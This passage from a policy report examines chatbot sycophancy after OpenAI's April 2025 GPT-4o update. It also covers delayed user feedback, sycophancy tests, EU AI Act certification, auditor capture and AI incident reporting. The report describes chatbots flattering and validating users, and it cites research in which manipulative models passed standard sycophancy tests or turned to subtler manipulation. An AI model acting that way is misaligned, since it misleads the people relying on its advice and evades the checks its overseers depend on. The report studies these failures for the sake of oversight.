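These tests work best for people who are already suspicious. A user can submit a business plan she knows is bad, but she can't use that method on the plan she believes in and needs advice about. Asking again in neutral terms is more useful because she doesn't need to know the answer beforehand.

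After noticing the flattery, some users wrote instructions telling ChatGPT to challenge them. Others skipped over the compliments, switched to a different chatbot or stopped discussing personal matters with AI. The flattery had already harmed a few users, including one who abandoned a project after realising that his confidence in it had come from ChatGPT's praise.

Others valued the validation, and some said it had helped them recognise abuse or get through a mental health crisis. The researchers estimate that about 10% of the discussions expressed positive feelings about sycophancy or related behaviour and 9.5% expressed serious concern. These estimates are rough because a program made them by looking for emotional words. People who never noticed the flattery also had no reason to join the discussions.

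Noshin and Sultana (2026), in *The Illusion of Agreement with ChatGPT*, analysed the same posts, so their paper isn't independent confirmation, but it includes a good example of a user changing their mind. The user asked ChatGPT about a conflict with a colleague, and it told them that their feelings were completely justified. They later decided that they had been reading too much into things and that following its advice would have escalated an imaginary conflict.

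### Momentary approval and considered judgement

That user might have given the answer a thumbs-up just after reading it and a thumbs-down a week later, after having time to reflect, hear other views and see what followed. The first rating would express momentary approval, and the second would express considered judgement.

The evidence counts against using users' momentary approval to train a model or to decide whether to release it. It is much less informative about their considered judgement, because participants in most of these experiments gave their ratings straight after the conversation. The GPT-4o update therefore doesn't show that users are unable to judge how a chatbot should behave.

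People's stated preferences also differ from what they reward. Naveed and Fain cite an international survey in which people mentioned truthfulness more often than any other value they wanted from AI. Ibrahim and colleagues found that people considered emotional support and validation much less important from an AI than from someone close to them, yet most chose the AI that provided both. But it is easy to say you value truth, so neither result proves that people would prefer the honest answer in a particular case.

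On reflection, people do not always prefer criticism, either. Someone who leaves an abusive partner after a chatbot takes her side may be grateful years later, and she may be right to be. People can also reflect at length and still be wrong if they never learn what they needed to know. For example, a man who drops a friend on a chatbot's advice may never hear the friend's side.

### Asking users better questions

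One remedy is to ask for ratings later. Suppose a tenant asks whether she can stop paying rent until her landlord repairs the heating, and a chatbot wrongly says yes. She may be pleased with the answer until she receives an eviction notice. In the earlier reward example, if delayed ratings of the flattering answer fell from 0.9 to 0.4 while the honest answer stayed at 0.5, the flattering answer could not earn the higher reward at any weight.

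Waiting for real consequences is slow, and many users would never reply. *RLHS* (2025) proposes simulating the consequences and collecting feedback based on them. Models trained with this simulated hindsight scored lower on immediate satisfaction than models trained the usual way, but they served users better, received higher later ratings and caused less regret. This is encouraging for advice whose consequences a developer can simulate accurately, but it is harder to see how the method would work for personal decisions, such as whether someone should forgive her sister.

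After the GPT-4o update, OpenAI promised to give long-term user satisfaction much more weight. That is better than relying on a single thumbs-up, but someone who has become dependent on a chatbot may be satisfied with it for years. In the three-week study, people felt increasingly understood by the sycophantic AI. A developer would also need to ask users about outcomes, such as whether the advice worked or whether they would make the same decision again.

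More specific questions could help even straight after a conversation. When Ibrahim and colleagues asked people to rate different kinds of support, the sycophantic AI scored higher than the neutral one for emotional support but not significantly higher for information and new perspectives. A single thumbs-up would have hidden that difference. People can also recognise sycophancy when asked about it. In *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026), participants rated highly sycophantic chatbots 2.3 standard deviations more sycophantic than others. But people may not think of it unprompted, since participants in the experiments by Cheng and colleagues often described sycophantic answers as "objective" or "fair".

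There is less evidence for giving people time to reflect, since none of these experiments tested a pause before rating. Conlon and Schwardmann found no sign that extra thinking time explained why their chatbot moved people away from their initial leanings, so a pause might do little without new information. A developer could instead show the user the best case for the other person in the quarrel before asking for a rating. This would be easy to test, and it would supply a perspective that Cheng and colleagues found sycophantic answers mentioned less often.

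Warning users doesn't seem to be enough. Cheng and colleagues told some participants that an answer came from an AI and others that it came from a person. Participants trusted the answer less when told it came from an AI, but its approval affected their judgement just as much. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) simulated perfectly rational users who knew that a chatbot might be flattering them. These users quickly became sceptical of an extremely sycophantic chatbot, but could still drift into false beliefs with a less obviously sycophantic one. Real people reason differently, but they are unlikely to be better at discounting flattery.

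### Sycophancy tests and expert vetoes

A developer can also test for sycophancy without asking users. One way is to describe the same conflict to a model twice, once from each side, and check whether it tells both people that they are not at fault. Nobody has to decide who was right. When Naveed and Fain tried this with 1,591 conflicts, the ordinary version of GPT-5.4-mini cleared both sides in 25% of them, the strongly sycophantic version in 63% and the accuracy-first version in 19%. Some of these answers may be reasonable, since a conflict can be nobody's fault, but a sharp rise after an update would be a clear warning.

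Another test compares feedback on a piece of work when the user does and doesn't say "I really like" it. The ordinary version gave warmer feedback after the comment in 95% of the comparisons that weren't ties, against 90% for the version instructed to flatter, so by this measure it was at least as sycophantic. A developer that ran only one of these tests could therefore get a misleading result.

Tests can also miss harmful behaviour that a model has learned in training. Williams and colleagues found that their manipulative models often scored no worse than the original model on standard tests for sycophancy. Adding safety examples to the training improved the models' scores on safety tests but did little to reduce the harmful behaviour. Using another model to remove bad conversations from the training data worked somewhat better, but sometimes led to subtler manipulation. These were small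 models in artificial settings, but the results are a good reason to keep people involved in deciding whether to release a model.

After the rollback, OpenAI said it would let volunteers try some updates before release, add sycophancy tests to its release process, and block a launch over concerns about behaviour even when A/B tests looked good. A veto for expert testers would probably have stopped the April update, but one case is weak evidence for a general rule. OpenAI had released several earlier updates to GPT-4o, and it hasn't said how often testers had doubts about those. If they had doubts about every update, a veto would stop good releases as well as bad ones.

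As this report argued earlier, experts have no special right to decide how warm a chatbot should be. But the Model Spec already discouraged sycophancy, so testers who objected to it would have been applying a published rule. A sensible compromise would be to delay a release when any tester has doubts, until the company has investigated them. In April 2025, OpenAI could have asked its testers what felt wrong, then given the new model each side of a few hundred arguments to see whether it agreed with both.

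## How expert certification works and what it can establish

In April 2025, OpenAI overruled the experts who tested GPT-4o, as it was free to do. Certification is meant to give outsiders a firmer basis for judging a product than the developer's own opinion of it.

### From a standard to a certificate

Suppose a company wants a certificate showing that its software for ranking job applicants treats women fairly. Someone first has to write a standard that turns fairness into requirements an assessor can check, which usually narrows what fairness means.

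*Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI* (Scharowski, Benk and colleagues, 2023) describes how criteria were developed for the Digital Trust Label, a Swiss label for digital services such as chatbots. Academic experts drew on a study of users to develop the criteria. Specialists in consumer protection and digital ethics then developed them further, and auditors and service providers helped make them checkable. The label has 35 criteria in four groups: security, data protection, reliability and "fair user interaction". The last group includes equal treatment of all users and a ban on using people's data to charge them different prices. Of the 12 lay people the researchers interviewed, 11 indicated that the security criteria covered what they had in mind, but only two indicated this for fair user interaction.

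The standard for the ranking software might require that the rates at which it wrongly rejects qualified men and qualified women differ by no more than 3 percentage points. By the value argument, technical expertise alone doesn't entitle anyone to choose that limit.

Next, the company assembles a file of evidence describing what the software is for, what data it learned from, how it performed in tests and how a recruiter can overrule it. The assessor depends heavily on this file. If the company never tested the software on people returning from a career break, the file won't show any problems the software has in assessing them.

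The assessor then examines the evidence, questions staff and may run her own tests. Suppose she tries 500 applications from qualified men and 500 from qualified women, and the software wrongly rejects 10% of the men and 11% of the women. The measured gap of 1 point is within the limit, but the margin of error with samples of this size is about 3.8 points, so the true gap could be as large as 4.8 points. She would need about 1,800 applications from each group to rule out a gap above 3 points. A standard that sets a limit without specifying how much testing to do therefore leaves the assessor a lot of discretion.

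If the software passes, the company gets a certificate with a defined scope, typically the product, its purpose, the edition of the standard and an expiry date. A certificate for software that ranks applicants to office jobs in Germany is not evidence about its use in hiring nurses in Poland. Under the Swiss scheme, a separate committee of auditing experts checks the assessor's report, and the company must fix any failures before it receives the label.

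The assessor then returns to check that the certificate still holds, a step called surveillance. The Swiss label lasts three years and includes two audits in that time.

*Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act* (Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues, 2026) explains that each EU country has a single national accreditation body, a public authority that examines private assessors and continues to monitor them. An assessor who certifies products has to meet different standards and show different skills from one who audits management, so a firm can be well qualified for one job and not for the other.

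### Certifying a product or an organisation

A product certificate covers a particular system, while a management-system certificate covers how an organisation runs its work. The best-known management-system standard for AI is ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in December 2023. It requires an organisation to assign responsibility for its AI systems, assess their risks and their effects on people, monitor them and correct what goes wrong. Independent assessors issue the certificates. Anthropic announced in January 2025 that it had obtained one.

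Such a certificate doesn't establish that any particular chatbot gives good answers. An assessor might confirm that a company tests every update for sycophancy, keeps the results and investigates failures. If the test itself is poor, the company can follow its procedure exactly and still release a model that flatters people.

A certified organisation can still make a substandard product. The French medical device company Poly Implant Prothèse held certification for its quality system while it was secretly filling breast implants with cheap industrial silicone, a fraud that came to light in 2010.

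Jacobs and colleagues argue that a single product inspection is inconclusive when a system keeps learning after release or is too opaque for anyone to predict its behavior. The ranking software might pass in January, then learn from the choices of recruiters who prefer men and grow steadily more biased against women. The January inspection could not detect that later bias, but an assessor can examine whether the company would notice it and what it would do next.

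Jacobs and colleagues therefore want assessors to examine both the system and the organisation, and to keep checking while the system is in use. They criticise the AI Act as adopted in 2024 because, for some products, it allows assessors to examine only the system. The Commission's proposal to amend the Act would fix that, but they object that it would also allow assessors to examine only the organisation for some products. All four researchers work for Germany's accreditation body, which has an obvious interest in more outside assessment. Their argument is still sound, because each kind of assessment misses failures that the other could catch.

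Users also seem to care whether a certificate covers the application itself or the management system. In an experiment reported in *How to Certify AI* (Kahdan, Stead and Salge, 2024), people found application certificates more trustworthy than management-system certificates for high-risk uses. For low-risk uses, management-system certificates appeared to work best. This pattern is reasonable, since a patient wants to know whether a scanner works, while someone choosing a music app may only want to know that the company is respectable.

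### Self-assessment and outside assessment in the EU

The final EU AI Act, like the 2021 proposal, requires a conformity assessment for high-risk systems. A system can be high-risk because of its use, such as hiring, credit or education, or because it is part of a product that already needs outside assessment, such as many medical devices. Who carries out the assessment depends on the category, as the European Commission's *Article 43* sets out.

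| System | Who assesses it before sale | When the duties start |
|---|---|---|
| Biometric systems, such as face recognition | The provider, if it has fully applied the official standards and doesn't prefer an outsider; otherwise an outside assessor | 2 December 2027 |
| Other listed uses, such as hiring, credit and education | The provider | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in products that already need outside assessment | Usually an outside assessor, under the rules for that product | 2 August 2028 |

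The Act calls the outside assessors "notified bodies". They are mostly private organisations that a national authority has approved.

The middle row covers many of the systems that affected parties worry about most. Under a procedure in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex VI*, a company that sells software for ranking job applicants checks its own quality system and technical documents and declares that they comply. No outsider has to examine the software before employers start using it, so this procedure isn't expert certification as defined at the start. By contrast, an outside assessor will normally check an AI component that keeps a lift from falling.

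Self-assessment has some value because the provider has to do the work and keep the documents, and the authorities can inspect them later and impose penalties. But Jacobs and colleagues point out that the procedure requires only a one-time check of the provider's quality system, without the continuing surveillance that outside assessment brings. The Commission can move these uses to outside assessment if it finds that self-assessment isn't protecting people well enough, though it has to consider whether there are enough qualified assessors.

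Some systems seem to go unassessed by accident. A product's AI component counts as high-risk only if the product itself needs outside assessment, and most custom-made medical devices don't, however dangerous they are. Jacobs and colleagues note that AI built into these devices can therefore fall outside the Act's high-risk requirements altogether, and they want this gap closed urgently.

None of these duties applies yet. The Digital Omnibus on AI, a law amending the Act, entered into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed them. FEDIL, a Luxembourg business federation, lists the original dates as 2 August 2026 for the uses in the first two rows and 2 August 2027 for products. According to the law firm COBALT, the law postponed them because the official standards, the assessment system and the Commission's guidelines were all unfinished. Assessors can't check a product against an unfinished standard.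 But applicants whom software rejects in the meantime will wait 16 months longer for the protection they were promised.

A completed assessment lets a provider put the CE mark on a product and sell it across the EU, but Jacobs and colleagues warn that the mark doesn't protect the provider if someone sues over a defective product, since a court can still find the product unsafe.

### Chatbots and the models behind them

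Most general chatbots fall outside the high-risk rules. The rules cover a chatbot only if its intended purpose is high-risk, for example if a company sells it to interview job applicants or decide who gets a loan. An assistant for drafting emails, answering questions and keeping people company doesn't need a conformity assessment, even if millions of people use it. Bing chat, which insulted its users, and GPT-4o, which flattered them, were both general assistants of this kind, so the assessment would not have covered either.

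*The European Commitment to Human-Centered Technology* (2024) places these chatbots in the Act's "limited risk" class, where the main obligation is to tell people they are dealing with an AI. The Omnibus postponed some of the Act's obligations, but SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* notes that the general starting date of 2 August 2026 still stands. Disclosure is useful, but the users who grew attached to GPT-4o already knew it was an AI.

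The Act regulates the models behind chatbots separately. Since August 2025, a company that supplies a general-purpose model, one that can do many different tasks, has had to:

- keep technical documentation;
- give information to businesses that build on the model;
- have a policy for complying with EU copyright law;
- publish a summary of the material it used for training.

Providers of the most powerful models have further duties because these models could cause harm on a very large scale. The Act presumes that a model is in this group if training it took more than 10²⁵ calculations. The provider must evaluate the model, including by trying to make it misbehave, and reduce the risks it finds. It must also secure the model against attack and report serious incidents.

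These duties come closer to addressing what went wrong with ChatGPT and Grok, but they don't amount to certification, because no assessor has to declare a model fit for release. The Commission's AI Office supervises the providers, and the Omnibus has expanded its enforcement role, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). For a model that changes every few weeks, an office that can demand information and impose fines may be more useful than a certificate. But the office would usually act after release, and the Act focuses on large-scale dangers, so everyday failings such as flattery may get little attention.

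### American audit laws and the White House accord

The United States has no federal equivalent of the EU's assessments. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board. The accord is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court. The Associated Press described it as an agreement to "self-police".

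An auditor under such an accord needs a standard to audit against. If a company writes its own safety rules and pays an auditor to confirm that it follows them, it can pass with very weak rules. The audit would still be useful because it would expose a company that ignored its own rules, but it wouldn't establish that the rules were good.

Some states want audits to have legal force. Illinois's SB 315 includes an audit requirement that begins in 2028. Two California bills from 2025 took up the questions of what a certificate should be worth and who should be allowed to audit:

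- SB 813, as introduced, would have had the state's attorney general approve private bodies to certify AI systems. A developer with a certificate could have used it as a defence if someone sued over an injury.
- AB 1405 proposed a public register of AI auditors, with a way for people to report misconduct by an auditor.

SB 813 originally took the opposite position to Europe on liability by offering certified developers a legal defence. This would give developers a strong reason to seek certification and reward those who took safety seriously, but it would also make any mistake by the assessor much more serious. Suppose a certified chatbot gives a user dangerous medical advice that the assessor didn't test for. In Europe, she could still sue the developer for a defective product, but under the original bill she might have lost because of a certificate she had never heard of. Such a defence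 seems acceptable only for harms that the assessor tested for.

### What certificates do to users' trust

People say they would trust AI more if it were certified. Scharowski and colleagues surveyed 302 Swiss adults, who each picked one low-stakes use of AI, such as route planning, and one high-stakes use, such as medical diagnosis. Participants rated how much they would trust each system from 0 to 100, learned about the Digital Trust Label, and then rated the same systems again, assuming each had the label.

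| | Without label | With label |
|---|---|---|
| Trust, low stakes | 66.7 | 73.3 |
| Trust, high stakes | 49.4 | 58.5 |
| Willingness to use, low stakes | 71.5 | 76.2 |
| Willingness to use, high stakes | 52.9 | 61.3 |

The label had more effect where the stakes were higher, but people still trusted a labelled system for diagnosis or hiring less than an unlabelled one for music or directions. The true effect may be smaller than the measured one, because everyone gave the second rating just after reading about the label and could easily guess what the researchers were interested in. There was also no comparison group that rated the systems twice without reading about the label.

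The systems were also imaginary, and none deserved more trust than another, so the study shows that a label raises trust but not whether it helps people tell a good system from a bad one. Although 81% of participants preferred an AI with the label, only 55% agreed that the label addressed their concerns. Some interviewees pointed out that it gave no information about the AI's accuracy, and worried that it could lead to "blind trust". *Beyond Black Boxes* (2026) also found that labels make people more willing to adopt AI because they trust it more, which helps companies but helps users only if the labels are accurate.

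*Certified But Imperfect*, a summary by the AI consulting company OwnYourAI, describes a study presented at CHI 2026, a conference on how people interact with computers. The study had 644 people use an AI to identify bacterial infestation. Before they started, those who were told that the system was certified trusted it about 11% more and were about 5% less vigilant. After they had used it, participants' trust depended mainly on how reliable it had been. An unreliable system disappointed people more if they had been told it was certified.

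That result is fairly reassuring for systems whose mistakes users can see. Someone who finds out within ten minutes that the AI is often wrong will correct for it, even if the system is certified. But a rejected job applicant never gets to compare the software's decision with the right answer, and many people who ask a chatbot for medical advice can't either, so the certificate may have a lasting effect on how much they trust the system.

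The certificate also led people to follow correct advice from the unreliable system more often. This would be a clear benefit if they were no more likely to follow its wrong advice.

For OwnYourAI's *Certified AI System = Trustworthy?*, another study from the same conference, researchers interviewed 15 AI experts and 15 lay users. Lay users tended to treat a certificate as a clear sign that they could trust a system, while experts wanted to know how rigorous the certification process was. Both groups wanted an independent certifier and had little confidence in private companies to do the job. To stop fake certificates, experts suggested technical measures such as cryptographic labels, while lay users mostly wanted strict laws and penalties. Interviews with 30 people can show what kinds of opinion exist, but not how common they are.

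The experts' question is the right one, but most users can't answer it. They would need to know what the standard required, how many cases the assessor tried and who paid her. So the people most likely to rely on a certificate are the least able to judge whether they should. Printing the main test result on the label would partly help. "Wrongly rejects 11 in 100 qualified women and 10 in 100 qualified men" is more informative than "fair", and people who disagree about what fairness means could still use it.

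### Certification and user participation compared

| | Expert certification | User participation |
|---|---|---|
| Kinds of harm found | Harms named in the standard, including some that nobody could notice from a single case | Harms people notice in their own lives, including some that no standard mentions |
| Timing | Mostly before sale, then at set intervals | Before release, if the developer asks, and at any time afterwards |
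| Independence | The assessor is an outsider, but the developer usually chooses and pays her | Users don't depend on the developer for an income, but it often chooses the participants and the questions |
| Accountability | A named assessor signs a statement and can lose her accreditation | No participant answers for what the group missed |
| Cost | The developer pays fees and staff, which is hardest for small firms | Cheap if users work unpaid; expensive if organisers pay people properly and give them time |
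| Contested values | The standard settles them, often without showing that there was a choice | People can argue about them openly, but may not reach an answer |

The first row gives the best reason for wanting both. A woman rejected by the ranking software knows only that she didn't get an interview, but an assessor with a few thousand applications can see that the software rejects women slightly more often than men. On the other hand, no assessor would have reported the grief people felt when OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o, because no standard treated the loss of a chatbot as a harm.

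Certification is a heavier expense for small companies than for large ones. If an assessment costs £50,000, a company with 100,000 customers pays 50p per customer, while a start-up with 100 customers pays £500 per customer. Compulsory certification could therefore protect large companies from competitors as well as users from bad products. This is a reason to make the burden depend on how much damage a system could do, which is roughly what the EU tries to do with its risk categories.

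Certification handles contested values worst. When a committee writes a threshold such as 3 percentage points into a standard, the number soon looks like a technical fact, and the assessor has no authority to question it. The German engineering academy acatech describes a white paper that recommends involving citizens in certification and calls for a public debate about which systems should need it. Involving citizens would matter most while experts are still writing the standard, because the important choices have been made by the time an assessor applies it.

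### Whether certificates go stale

A certificate describes the system the assessor examined, and developers keep changing their systems. An annual inspection would almost certainly have missed the flattering version of GPT-4o, which lasted only a few days.

The people interviewed for the CHI study disagreed about how often to recheck a certified system. Experts wanted a check whenever the developer updates it, whereas lay users preferred a yearly check. The experts have the better argument, since an update can change a system's behaviour well before the next yearly check. But a full assessment after every update would often be impossible. If a developer updates its model every month and an assessment takes six weeks, each version will be replaced before its assessment is finished. It would be more practical to rerun a fixed set of tests after each update, and to repeat the full assessment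 once a year or when the test results change noticeably.

EU law requires a new assessment after a "substantial modification". *Update Opacity* (Ferrario and Hatherley, 2026) explains this as a change that the provider didn't plan for in the original assessment and that either affects whether the system meets the requirements or alters its purpose. The paper argues that this test misses many changes that matter to users.

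Suppose an AI has to detect at least 90% of tumours in scans to keep its certificate. The certified version detects 95%. An update then reduces false alarms but lowers the detection rate to 91%. The system still meets the requirement, so it may not need a new assessment. But it now misses 90 of every 1,000 patients with a tumour, instead of 50. A radiologist who has spent a year learning how far she can rely on the system sees no change on her screen and now trusts it too much.

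Ferrario and Hatherley propose thresholds, so that users hear about a change only when it is large enough to affect how they should use the system. They think users would stop reading the announcements if every update had one. The information also has to suit the person who needs it. A doctor in an emergency can't read technical notes, but she could read one line about missed tumours. Each update should probably be compared with the version users last heard about. Otherwise, if the threshold is 2 percentage points, five updates that each lower detection by 1 point would take it from 95% to 90% without users being told.

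Another reply to the criticism is to have the assessor approve future changes in advance. The US medical device regulator lets developers submit a plan of the changes they expect to make and how they will test each one. The EU Act has a similar exemption for systems that continue to learn, if the provider described the changes in the original assessment. This works well for a system with one job, because the developer can list what might change and measure it. It would work much less well for a general chatbot, because an update can have effects the developer didn't plan, such as the flattery that resulted from OpenAI's April 2025 update.

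A management-system certificate stays valid through updates more easily because it covers how a company makes them. This is an advantage, but it exists partly because the certificate doesn't cover how the latest version behaves. The criticism about updates therefore holds for any certificate that uses a January test as evidence of how a general chatbot behaves in June. It is much weaker for a certificate covering a narrow product whose developer reruns the tests after each update and publishes the results.

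### Whether companies can capture their assessors

An assessor is captured when she serves the company she is supposed to be checking, which can happen even if she isn't corrupt. Under the EU Act, a provider of biometric systems that needs an outside assessment can choose any notified body qualified to do it, and will naturally avoid those with a reputation for failing applicants. Jacobs and colleagues note that other scholars have criticised the Act for relying on private assessors who have contracts with the providers. Lay people interviewed by Scharowski and colleagues also wanted auditors to have no financial ties to the organisations they audit.

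An experiment in pollution control provides good evidence that this arrangement can distort results. The economist Esther Duflo and colleagues ran it for two years in the Indian state of Gujarat and published the results in 2013. Factories there normally chose and paid their own auditors, who systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were typically higher. For some factories, the researchers instead assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had a sample of their readings rechecked. These auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories then reduced their pollution.

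Defenders of the EU system can answer that accreditation already deals with this, since notified bodies must be impartial and the national accreditation body monitors them. The Act also removes the company's choice of assessor where the temptation might be worst. A public authority assesses biometric systems that need outside assessment if police, immigration or asylum authorities are going to use them. These protections are sensible, but Gujarat's experience suggests that rules about honesty work better when assessors don't depend on the company for their next contract.

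The Gujarat reforms might be harder to apply to AI. Anyone with the right equipment can measure a chimney's emissions again, but two competent people can disagree about whether a chatbot's answer was respectful, so a lenient assessor is harder to catch. Random assignment also requires enough assessors to choose from. If only a handful of organisations can test the most powerful models, and their staff used to work for the developers or hope to, changing who pays them will solve only part of the problem.

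Outside assessors also need access to a company's internal information, and Scharowski and colleagues describe a dispute among researchers about this. External auditors may not be able to see internal processes that a company treats as trade secrets. Internal auditors can see them, but companies don't usually publish the findings, and it is often unclear whether anyone acts on them. An assessor who depends on the company's goodwill for information may go easy on it even if somebody else pays her fee. A legal right to the information could help.

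The risk of capture is no argument for self-assessment, since a provider has an even stronger interest in passing than an outside assessor has in passing it. Even a lenient outsider may ask about something the company would rather ignore. The serious danger is that users will trust a captured assessor's certificate more than they would trust the company's own word. The CE mark makes this more likely because it looks almost the same whether or not a notified body was involved. If one was, its identification number appears beside the mark, but hardly anyone will know what the number means.

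## Connecting user reports to certification and regulation

An assessor who rechecks a system once a year could learn a lot from the people who used it in the meantime, and so could a regulator. But someone first has to collect users' reports, check them and pass them on.

### The path of one report

Suppose a passenger with a peanut allergy asks an airline's chatbot whether the curry on her flight contains nuts, and it says no. She also asks the crew, who tell her the sauce contains peanuts. The airline built the chatbot on another company's model, which had classed peanuts as legumes rather than nuts. Nobody was hurt, but the next passenger may not ask the crew.

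Her report has to get through eight steps to protect that passenger:

1. **Intake.** She finds somewhere to send the report and includes the chatbot's exact answer.
2. **Checking.** Somebody repeats her question several times to see how often the mistake occurs.
3. **Grouping.** Somebody puts her report with similar ones, perhaps about a hotel's chatbot that uses the same model.
4. **Severity.** Somebody decides that a mistake that could kill a person comes before one about baggage fees.
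5. **Notice.** The airline and the model's developer both hear about it.
6. **Fix.** The airline adds an instruction to its system prompt, and the developer corrects the model.
7. **Retest.** Somebody repeats the original question and tries related ones, for example about almonds, which botanists don't class as nuts either.
8. **Public record.** Somebody publishes what went wrong and what changed, so that other companies can check their own chatbots.

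*FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 existing channels for reporting AI problems, run by developers, security organisations and incident databases. Even many AI researchers didn't know which channels existed or which one to use, so reports can fail at the first step. Only three of the 12 channels let people report anonymously.

Attempts to check user reports often fail because the reports lack detail. One reporting form has 53 fields and another has seven. Developers told researchers that they need to know the model's version, how the user accessed it and where the user was, but most forms ask only for the model's name, which an airline passenger, for example, probably couldn't supply.

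Grouping and notice look like the weakest steps. Dai and colleagues point out that schemes for reporting flaws usually try to resolve each report separately, without looking for patterns. They know of no public system in mainstream use that pools individual reports about an AI system and acts on the result. Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that developers share reports with competitors, even when the same flaw could plausibly affect several models, so the hotel's guests may stay at risk if the passenger tells only the airline.

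*Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance* (2026) found no public evidence of monitoring or incident reporting after roughly four-fifths of the known AI incidents it examined. Some companies may have kept private records, but people outside those companies can't use them to learn about the risks.

### One form for many recipients

In 2025, Longpre and others proposed a standard way to report flaws in general-purpose AI, with a sample workflow. FLARE-AI turns the proposal into a working form that accepts any flaw, whether or not it has harmed anyone, so the passenger's near miss would qualify.

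The form begins with three yes-or-no questions: whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intentions could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. A yes to the third question ends the form and directs the person to the proper authorities, because even submitting such material as evidence may be a crime. The other answers determine which questions come next. Only six fields are required, though a full report can have up to 30.

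FLARE-AI then produces a report that other organisations' software can read. The person can keep it or send it to several developers, security bodies and databases at once. This deals with the problem of notice, because nobody has to fill in a separate form for each company.

It is less clear that ordinary users would find the form easy. The 49 experts who advised on it came from organisations such as AI companies, universities and security bodies, and security researchers tried the early versions. Longpre and colleagues haven't yet measured whether the system leads to more reports or faster fixes. The system doesn't prepare reports for regulators such as the EU's AI Office, although some recipients could forward them.

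### What incident databases record

Several public databases already collect AI incidents. The AI Incident Database accepts submissions from the public and holds more than 1,600 reports from news, industry and academic sources, according to Rowe and colleagues. The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor uses language models to find incidents in international news, and lists more than 17,000. The MIT AI Risk Repository adds further labels to entries from the AI Incident Database.

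These collections mostly record events that made the news. Dai and colleagues cite, for example, an entry about police in New Orleans using facial recognition software despite a ban. The entry documents misuse by the police, but it doesn't help anyone estimate how often the software identifies the wrong person.

Someone writing a standard could use the databases to learn what has gone wrong before, but the number of entries depends on what journalists cover. Journalists wouldn't report that a passenger avoided a curry, so the databases might contain nothing about it even if 50 passengers had the same experience.

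### What EU law will require

The EU AI Act will make some user reports part of legally required monitoring. Article 72, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Chapter IX*, requires the provider of a high-risk system to collect and analyse evidence about how the system performs throughout its lifetime. The evidence can come from the organisations using the system or from "other sources". Those sources could include job applicants or patients, but the article doesn't require the provider to ask them.

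The provider must follow a written monitoring plan, which is part of the technical documentation. The Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance and a template for these plans. Adding a section to the template on reports from affected parties would be a simple way to include those reports in monitoring.

Article 73 covers serious incidents. These include deaths, serious damage to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. The provider must report one as soon as it establishes that its system caused the incident or was reasonably likely to have done so. The European Commission's *Article 73* gives these outer limits, counted from when the provider or the organisation using the system becomes aware of the incident:

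| Incident | Latest time for the report |
|---|---|
| Most serious incidents | 15 days |
| A death | 10 days |
| A widespread infringement or serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |

The report goes to the market surveillance authority (the national regulator for products on sale) in the country where the incident happened. The provider then has to investigate and correct the problem. It must tell the authority before changing the system in a way that might obscure the cause. The authority must take appropriate measures within seven days of receiving the report.

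Starting the reporting deadline when a provider learns of an incident gives providers a reason not to look, because one that never looks may never have to report. Article 72 is supposed to prevent this by requiring providers to monitor their systems for incidents. The two articles will work well together only if that monitoring reaches the people who are harmed.

Neither article would help the airline passenger, because a chatbot that answers questions about meals isn't normally a high-risk system and a near miss isn't a serious incident. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) describes a dispute over how much companies should report. Some researchers want companies to report every incident and near miss, because harms that look trivial individually can be severe in total. But wider reporting means more work for companies and regulators, especially if somebody has to read each report.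 A reasonable compromise would be to require immediate reports of serious incidents and periodic totals for near misses.

Articles 72 and 73 will probably have little practical effect until the postponed high-risk rules start, in December 2027 for uses such as hiring and in August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The Commission published draft guidance and a reporting template for Article 73 in September 2025, when it still expected the reporting duty to begin in August 2026. A&O Shearman's *The European Commission publishes draft guidance for serious AI incidents* notes that the draft doesn't cover the most powerful general-purpose models, whose providers report serious incidents under a different article.

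Anyone with grounds to think someone has broken the AI Act can also complain directly to a market surveillance authority, according to Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which shows the amended law. The authority must take complaints into account, but the Act doesn't require it to investigate each one. Someone seriously affected by a decision can also ask the organisation that made it to explain the part a high-risk AI system played. The explanation could give a rejected job applicant enough information to make a useful complaint.

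If an authority finds that a high-risk system complies with the Act but still endangers people's health, safety or rights, it can require the company to remove the danger. This is the Act's most important link between user reports and certification, because evidence from use can lead to action even against a system that passed its assessment.

Complaints about general-purpose models are more restricted. The Act gives businesses that build on such a model a specific right to complain about its provider, but that provision doesn't mention the model's users. Orrick explains that under the 2026 amendments, the AI Office supervises systems that a company builds on its own model and AI built into very large platforms. ChatGPT would fall in the first group and Grok on X in the second. A national authority would still supervise the airline's chatbot, because the airline and the model's developer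 are different companies.

Reporting duties are rare elsewhere. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) identifies California as the other jurisdiction with compulsory AI incident reporting as of May 2026. California's law concerns catastrophic risks from the most powerful models. In *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026), 78 of the 105 entries on serious-incident reporting record that no rule exists. Britain had 44 provisions across the study's four areas of AI governance, but only two on reporting incidents.

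### From individual reports to a harmed group

Complaints from rejected applicants, whether one or many, can't show on their own that hiring software discriminates. Suppose a regulator receives 200 complaints, 70 of them from people over 50. That is fewer than the 100 one would expect if over-50s made up half of all applicants, but more than the 40 one would expect if they made up a fifth.

Dai, Gradu and colleagues (2025), in *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence*, build a statistical method on this comparison. It relies on the following relationship:

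share of reports ÷ share of applicants = relative risk × relative reporting

Relative risk is how often the system harms members of the group compared with the average person. Relative reporting is how many reports the group makes per harm, compared with the average. In the example, over-50s make 35% of the reports and 20% of the applications, so the left-hand side is 1.75.

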